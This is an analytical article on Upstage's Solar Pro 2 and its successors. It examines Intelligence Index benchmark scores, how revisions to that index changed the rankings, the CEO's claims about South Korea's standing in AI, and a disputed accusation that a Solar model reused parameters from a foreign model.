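The reduction in computation is much smaller. The other three models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token: about 32 billion in Kimi K2, 37 billion in DeepSeek V3 and 17 billion in Llama 4 Maverick. Solar Pro 2 uses all 31 billion for every token. It therefore does about as much arithmetic per token as Kimi K2 and nearly twice as much as Llama 4 Maverick, and in reasoning mode it generates many more tokens to reach its score.

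LG's EXAONE 4.0 is almost the same size as Solar Pro 2, at 32 billion parameters, and scored six points higher. Together, the two results are good evidence that a model of about 30 billion parameters could come within 10 to 15 points of the best in the world in mid-2025, and that two Korean companies knew how to build one.

Solar Pro 2 was also cheaper. LLMBase lists it at $0.50 per million tokens for both input and output, and Grok 4 at $3 for input and $15 for output. For a customer who sends three tokens for every one received, Grok 4 costs an average of $6 per million, or twelve times as much. The difference in an actual bill would depend on how much reasoning text each model writes. Asia Business Daily published an Artificial Analysis chart of performance against cost, and noted that Grok 4 ranked in the middle or lower on value for money.

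### "Shoulder to shoulder"

Kim's statement exists in at least two English versions. In Asia Business Daily, he described Solar Pro 2 as "developed with domestic technology". In KoreaTechDesk, he described it as "developed entirely with Korean technology", which is a stronger claim and harder to check. In both versions, he said the model stands shoulder to shoulder with the world's best.

How accurate that phrase is depends on which models Kim meant. Solar Pro 2 in reasoning mode scored five points higher than GPT-4.1, a current OpenAI model released three months earlier. If GPT-4.1 counts as one of the world's top models, the comparison is fair, with the qualification about reasoning. But OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro scored 70 and 71 on the same chart, and the next two models above Solar Pro 2, Claude 4 Sonnet and MiniMax M1, were five points ahead of it. Solar Pro 2 was in the second tier of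 models and was unusually small for that tier.

Kim added that Upstage would help South Korea join the world's top three in AI, a government goal, and then take the lead in the global market. The chart offers some support for a top-three place, though Kim did not mention it. Ranking countries by their best model puts the United States first with 73, China second with 69 and South Korea third with EXAONE's 64. South Korea would be third even if Solar Pro 2 were its only model, because the only other country on the chart was France, whose one entry, Mistral's Magistral Small, scored 55. But a ranking of four countries is weak evidence, especially since Magistral Small is not Mistral's largest model. Solar Pro 2 was also 11 points behind the best Chinese model.

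Upstage said in the same announcement that its next model would have 100 billion parameters.

### Musk's reply and the press

According to Asia Business Daily, Elon Musk reposted the announcement on X and commented that Grok was still number one and was improving rapidly. The newspaper's English quotation was probably translated into Korean and back, so the wording may not be Musk's.

Musk was right about Grok 4's ranking. When xAI launched the model earlier in July, Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 73, ahead of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 70, according to a statement that Notebookcheck quoted. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* also reported that it led the index. Musk was defending his own product in his reply and, as far as Asia Business Daily quoted him, gave no opinion of Upstage's Solar Pro 2, though the newspaper took the reply as a sign of his interest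 in it.

The trade press mostly repeated the comparison with well-known models. KoreaTechDesk put the win over GPT-4.1 in its headline and said the result showed that Korean innovation could rival and even outperform models from the largest technology companies. It also gave the date of the announcement, 21 July, as the model's release date. In Taiwan, Chen and Kuo, in *South Korea's Solar Pro 2 takes global stage*, wrote of "elite performance levels" and of attention from leading technology companies. Neither KoreaTechDesk nor Asia Business Daily mentioned that GPT-4.1 and most of the other models Solar Pro 2 beat had answered without a reasoning phase.

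Two days after the announcement, Asia Business Daily treated Solar Pro 2 and EXAONE as a good sign for the government's top-three goal and for sovereign AI, the effort to reduce the country's dependence on foreign AI companies. The article was more cautious about the rest of that effort, citing a Dell report in which half of those surveyed called cost the biggest obstacle and 47% pointed to government departments running separate projects that did not fit together.

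## How the standing changed and what Kim claimed next, August 2025 to December 2026

Artificial Analysis retired version 2.0 of the Intelligence Index on 4 August 2025, two weeks after Upstage announced Solar Pro 2's score of 58. It has revised the index twelve times since then, mostly by replacing tests that the best models had mastered with harder ones. On later versions, Solar Pro 2 scored about 15 and then about 7.5. Kim kept citing the index in 2026, and revisions caused the same problem for his newer claims.

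### Solar Pro 2 on later versions

The table follows the version history published by Artificial Analysis. Solar Pro 2's scores are for reasoning mode.

| Version | In use | Main tests added | Tests dropped | Solar Pro 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | February to 4 August 2025 | | | 58 |
| 2.1 | 5 to 6 August 2025 | IFBench, AIME 2025 | MATH-500, AIME 2024 | Unknown |
| 2.2 | 6 August to 1 September 2025 | Long documents (AA-LCR) | None | Unknown |
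| 3.0 | September to December 2025 | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | None | Unknown |
| 4.0 | January to June 2026 | Office work (GDPval-AA), factual recall (AA-Omniscience), research physics (CritPt) | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | 14.9 |
| 4.1 and 4.1.1 | June to September 2026 | Harder versions of the agent tests | IFBench | Unknown |
| 4.2 to 4.3.2 | September to October 2026 | Long office projects (AA-Briefcase), long PDFs, business software | GPQA Diamond | Probably 7.5 |
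| 5.0 and 5.0.1 | Since October 2026 | Changes to real software (FrontierCode), scientific work at a command line, HLE-Diamond | SciCode, AA-LCR, GDPval-AA, Humanity's Last Exam | Unknown |

The two tests dropped in version 2.1 had supplied 21 of Solar Pro 2's 58 points. By version 5.0, all seven original tests were gone, although HLE-Diamond is a successor to Humanity's Last Exam. Raschka, who lists index scores in his gallery of model designs, keeps each version's scores separate because score differences between versions may come from the tests as well as the models.

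Design for Online lists the 14.9 in an assessment dated 5 May 2026, when version 4.0 was in use, and ranks the model 225th of 365 on the index. Opper gives 7.5 for the "previous version" and ranks the model 368th of 525 on its own list. These ranks can't be compared directly with the July 2025 rank of 12th, which came from a chart of about twenty selected models.

Opper doesn't say which version it means, but the weights offer a clue. In version 4.1, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), Humanity's Last Exam counted for 12%, SciCode for 8% and GPQA Diamond for 6%. With Solar Pro 2's known results, those three tests alone give:

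0.12 × 7.0 + 0.08 × 30.2 + 0.06 × 68.7 = 7.4

That would leave almost nothing from the other 74% of the index. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond and weighted the other two at 10% each, so they contribute 3.7 points and the rest contributes a more plausible 3.8. The 7.5 therefore probably comes from version 4.2 or one of the minor updates that followed.

Artificial Analysis now lists Solar Pro 2 as deprecated and recommends Solar Pro 3 instead.

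### Why the score fell

Much of the fall came from harder tests, which lowered every model's score. VentureBeat reported that when version 4.0 of the index came out, the top models scored 50 or below, compared with 73 on the previous version. The same proportional drop would have taken Solar Pro 2 from 58 to about 40. The effect was probably larger, because the versions between 2.0 and 4.0 had already made the index harder.

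The rest of the fall, from roughly 40 to 15, reflects Solar Pro 2's weakness on the new tests. Terminal-Bench Hard has 44 tasks, which each model attempts three times. Solar Pro 2 scored 3.0% in reasoning mode, or 4 successes in 132 attempts, and 4.5% in chat mode, or 6 successes. Opper's figure of 5% is evidently the chat-mode score, rounded. Upstage's next model, Solar Open 100B, was larger but scored only 2.3%, or 3 successes, according to Design for Online's *Solar Open 100B (Reasoning)*.

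Opper also lists 0% for long-context reasoning. Artificial Analysis (2025) built the test, AA-LCR, from sets of documents averaging about 100,000 tokens, and a model needs a context window of at least 128,000 tokens to score. Solar Pro 2's window holds about 66,000, so the documents do not fit and the zero does not measure how well the model reasons. The zero does count against the model for anyone who needs to process documents of that length, but it lowered its index total only slightly. LG's EXAONE 4.0, the closest Korean rival in size, scored 14% on the test, which would have added less than one point to Solar Pro 2's total at the 6% weight of version 4.1.

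The new tests also removed most of the benefit of reasoning mode, which had added 11 points on version 2.0. Artificial Analysis' later page *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Solar Pro 2 (Non-reasoning)* gives chat mode a score of 7. If that score comes from the same version as reasoning mode's 7.5, the two modes are now about half a point apart, within the index's margin of error of roughly one point. The index had dropped mathematics, where reasoning had helped most, and added agent tests, where reasoning had not helped.

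Solar Pro 2 kept its score but fell in rank as better models came out. The top score on version 4.0 rose from 50 in January 2026 to about 61 in May. Smaller models improved too. In June, Cohere's North Mini Code scored 27.6, nearly twice Solar Pro 2's 14.9. It has about as many parameters as Solar Pro 2 (30 billion) but uses only 3 billion of them for each token.

### The third country above 40

On 30 May 2026, Kim reportedly announced on Facebook that an unfinished Solar model had passed 40 on the index, and that only the United States and China had models above that score. He set targets of more than 50 for the summer and 60 by the end of the year. The little-known website aiscroll reported this in *South Korea Breaks Into US-China AI Top Tier*, which cites Kim's post.

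Korean newspapers confirmed the score two weeks later, but not the post or its numerical targets. At a media day on 16 June, Upstage said that the preview of Solar Open 2, its next open-weights model, had scored 44.4 on version 4.0. DigitalToday and Asia Business Daily both reported that Kim was aiming for the best open-source model by the end of the year. Upstage said Artificial Analysis had measured the 44.4 independently. Bizhankook's *Upstage Company Launched* reported that the score was not public because the model was still in development.

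The claim to be third depended on the threshold Kim chose. Mistral Medium 3.5, from France, scored 39.2 and missed it by less than a point. The Solar preview still scored higher than both Mistral's model and Command A+, from the Canadian company Cohere, which had 37.2. Upstage also compared the preview with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was ten months old by then. The leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, was 17 points ahead of the preview. Grok 4 had led Solar Pro 2 by 15 points in July 2025, so Upstage had roughly kept pace with the best models but had not caught up.

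Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.1 on the day of the media day. It replaced τ²-Bench Telecom, the test on which Upstage had just reported 98%, with a harder customer-service test set in a bank, and it dropped IFBench, another of Solar Open 2's strong tests. Scores fell across the board:

| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 or 4.1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5 |
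| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 | −11 |
| Solar Open 2 | 44.4 (preview) | 37 (release) | −7 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 39.2 | 30 | −9 |
| Command A+ | 37.2 | 23 | −14 |

The 37 comes from the Korean reporter Jung Hyun-jung's *Motif and Upstage First and Second in Global Performance Evaluation* (2026). Solar Open 2's score fell between the preview and the release, but the other rows show that its fall was in the middle of the range, so the harder tests are enough to explain it without the model having become worse.

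### Solar Pro 4 and the targets

Upstage released Solar Pro 4, its new commercial model, in August. It scored 42, compared with 14 for Solar Pro 3, according to Artificial Analysis' *Korean AI lab Upstage has released Solar Pro 4* (2026). Both scores are from the same version, so the improvement is real. Most of it came from the kinds of work that Solar Pro 2 had been bad at:

| Test | Solar Pro 3 | Solar Pro 4 |
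|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | 12% | 57% |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 31% | 71% |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 9% | 23% |
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work; human experts = 1000) | 498 | 1277 |
| AA-Omniscience (correct answers) | 19% | 19% |

The last row shows that factual knowledge did not improve. Solar Pro 4 did much better on the hallucination part of that test because it attempted only 41% of the questions, down from 92%. Attempting fewer questions is useful to a customer who prefers no answer to a wrong one.

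Upstage (2026) described Solar Pro 4's score of 42 as "on par with general-purpose frontier models" and listed four models that Solar Pro 4 had beaten, from Nvidia, Google, Mistral and Cohere. As in July 2025, the list left out the leaders. Claude Fable 5 had scored 60 on version 4.1 in June. DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored 52 and cost less than half as much as Solar Pro 4 for input and less than a quarter as much for output.

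Solar Pro 4 also scored below another Korean model on the index. Motif 3, from a startup with about 30 employees, scored 47, the highest of any model from outside the United States and China. This makes Kim's claim about South Korea's place stronger than it was in May, though Motif deserves more of the credit than Upstage.

Taken literally, Kim's summer target of 50 was missed, since Solar Pro 4 scored 42 and Solar Open 2 scored 37. But Kim set the target while version 4.0 was in use, and the five foreign models in the table of version changes lost 5 to 14 points in the move to version 4.1. If Solar Pro 4 had a similar drop, its 42 would correspond to between 47 and 56 on the old scale. It may well have passed 50 by the measure Kim had in mind, but there is no version 4.0 score to confirm this.

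Kim's target of 60 has lost its meaning in the same way, but the level it stood for can still be checked. In May, a score of 60 meant matching GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. Those models scored 55 and 56 on version 4.1, so Solar Pro 4 was 13 to 14 points short in August. Kim's other goal, to have the best open model by the end of the year, does not depend on a particular score. Solar Open 2 scored 37 in August, well below the 44 that the leading open models had reached in June.

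Solar Pro 4's own score then fell twice. A German edition of its Artificial Analysis page, *Solar Pro 4: Analyse von Intelligenz, Leistung und Preis*, gives it 27, apparently under version 4.3.2, judging by the tests on that page. Artificial Analysis' *Solar Pro 4*, which uses the version 5 tests, gives it 14. Solar Pro 3 also scored 14 in August, but on almost entirely different tests, so the matching scores do not mean that the models are equal.

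Terminal-Bench 2.1, AA-LCR and τ³-Banking had accounted for about 17 of Solar Pro 4's 42 points, and by version 5.0 all three had been replaced or dropped. Harder tests only partly explain the lower scores, because the model also lost ground against comparable models. Its score of 27 was well above the average for its price range, but its later score of 14 was below the median of 21.

One possible reason is tuning to known tests, which Korean commentators call "benchmaxing". Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the share of tests with private material to 40% in version 4.2 to make such tuning harder. In *What the Second Evaluation Left Behind* (2026), the business columnist Ahn Kwang-seop argues that the real problem with Korean models is that their scores swing whenever the test changes. The four models in the government's August evaluation averaged 87% of the available marks on a benchmark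 designed in Korea, but 38% on the Intelligence Index. The gap is suggestive but not conclusive, since the Korean benchmark may be easier. Solar Pro 4's fall fits Ahn's argument, but it could also mean that newer rivals were better at the tasks added in version 5.

### Practical use

By July 2026, Kim was playing down benchmark scores. When he presented Solar Open 2 on 22 July, he said people who tried it would find it useful at work, and that this mattered more than scores, as Ahn Se-jun reported in *Upstage Unveils 'Solar Open 2'* (2026). He pointed out that the model could run on two GPUs, while some recent models needed sixteen. The headline of the August press release for Solar Pro 4 was about the score of 42, but in the release Kim said that businesses need AI "to work practically, not just score well on tests".

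Kim's point is reasonable, and the history of the index supports it, but claims about practical use need evidence too. Upstage reported that developers had used Solar Pro 4 for more than 370 billion tokens within a week of its listing on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. This shows strong early interest, but it doesn't show how well the model did the work. Kim also called the listing proof that Upstage's technology "works at global scale", though a listing mainly shows that a model is available.

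The government tested use more directly in its evaluation, asking 49 heads of AI startups and 185 members of the public to rate four Korean models, including Solar Open 2. Converted to a five-point scale, the average ratings were 3.51 and 3.52, between "average" and "good". Upstage did not come first with either group, or in any of the other three parts of the evaluation.

Solar Pro 4 averaged 65 minutes per task on the version 5 tests, while the median for models at a similar price was under 7 minutes. It also wrote two and a half times as much text as the median model, although Upstage had advertised Solar Pro 4 as a way for companies to stop wasting money on tokens.

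### Is it Korean technology?

Kim described Solar Pro 2 as domestic technology in July 2025, but Upstage had built its earlier models from Mistral's and Microsoft's parameters. Upstage used its own methods to enlarge and train those models, though much of the knowledge in them came from abroad. Upstage did not disclose Solar Pro 2's starting point at launch, so "developed with domestic technology" may accurately describe Upstage's work on the model, but the claim that the model was "entirely" domestic is unproven.

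The question became more important with Solar Open 100B, which Upstage built for the government's sovereign AI project. The project funds domestic models and eliminates teams in stages, and its first-stage scoring included independence from foreign models. Upstage could have lost its place for secretly reusing foreign parameters.

On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the Korean startup Sionic AI, publicly accused Upstage of deriving Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu. His main evidence was that the two models' layer normalisation parameters were almost identical when compared by cosine similarity. These parameters, which rescale the numbers that pass through each layer, are a tiny part of a model.

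Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. It is a poor test for normalisation parameters because they usually start at 1 and stay positive. Two unrelated lists that both have an average of *μ* and a typical spread of *σ* around it will have a cosine similarity of about *μ*²/(*μ*² + *σ*²). If the spread is a tenth of the average, that is 1/1.01, or 0.99. Subtracting the average from each list first would remove this effect.

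Kim replied the next day at a public session in Seoul. He presented training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and explained that unrelated models also look alike on Ko's measure. Ko apologised on 3 January. This cleared Upstage of the specific charge, and the training records are good evidence that it trained the model from scratch. Upstage survived the January cut, which eliminated Naver and NC AI.

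Solar Open 2 has a clearer origin than Solar Pro 2. Upstage published the new model's weights and a technical report, and Lee Na-yeon's *Upstage Launches 'Solar Open 2'* (2026) says the company reused only 2.3% of the parameters of its own earlier model, the first Solar Open. That is a little over 2 billion parameters, or about 1% of the new model's 250 billion. Kim's description of Solar Open 2 as built with "our technology" is therefore much better supported than his claim about Solar Pro 2. In August the government advanced Upstage, LG and SK Telecom to the project's final stage, and it plans to choose two winners in early 2027, according to Park Jong-jin's *Upstage, LG and SKT Advance to Final Stage* (2026).
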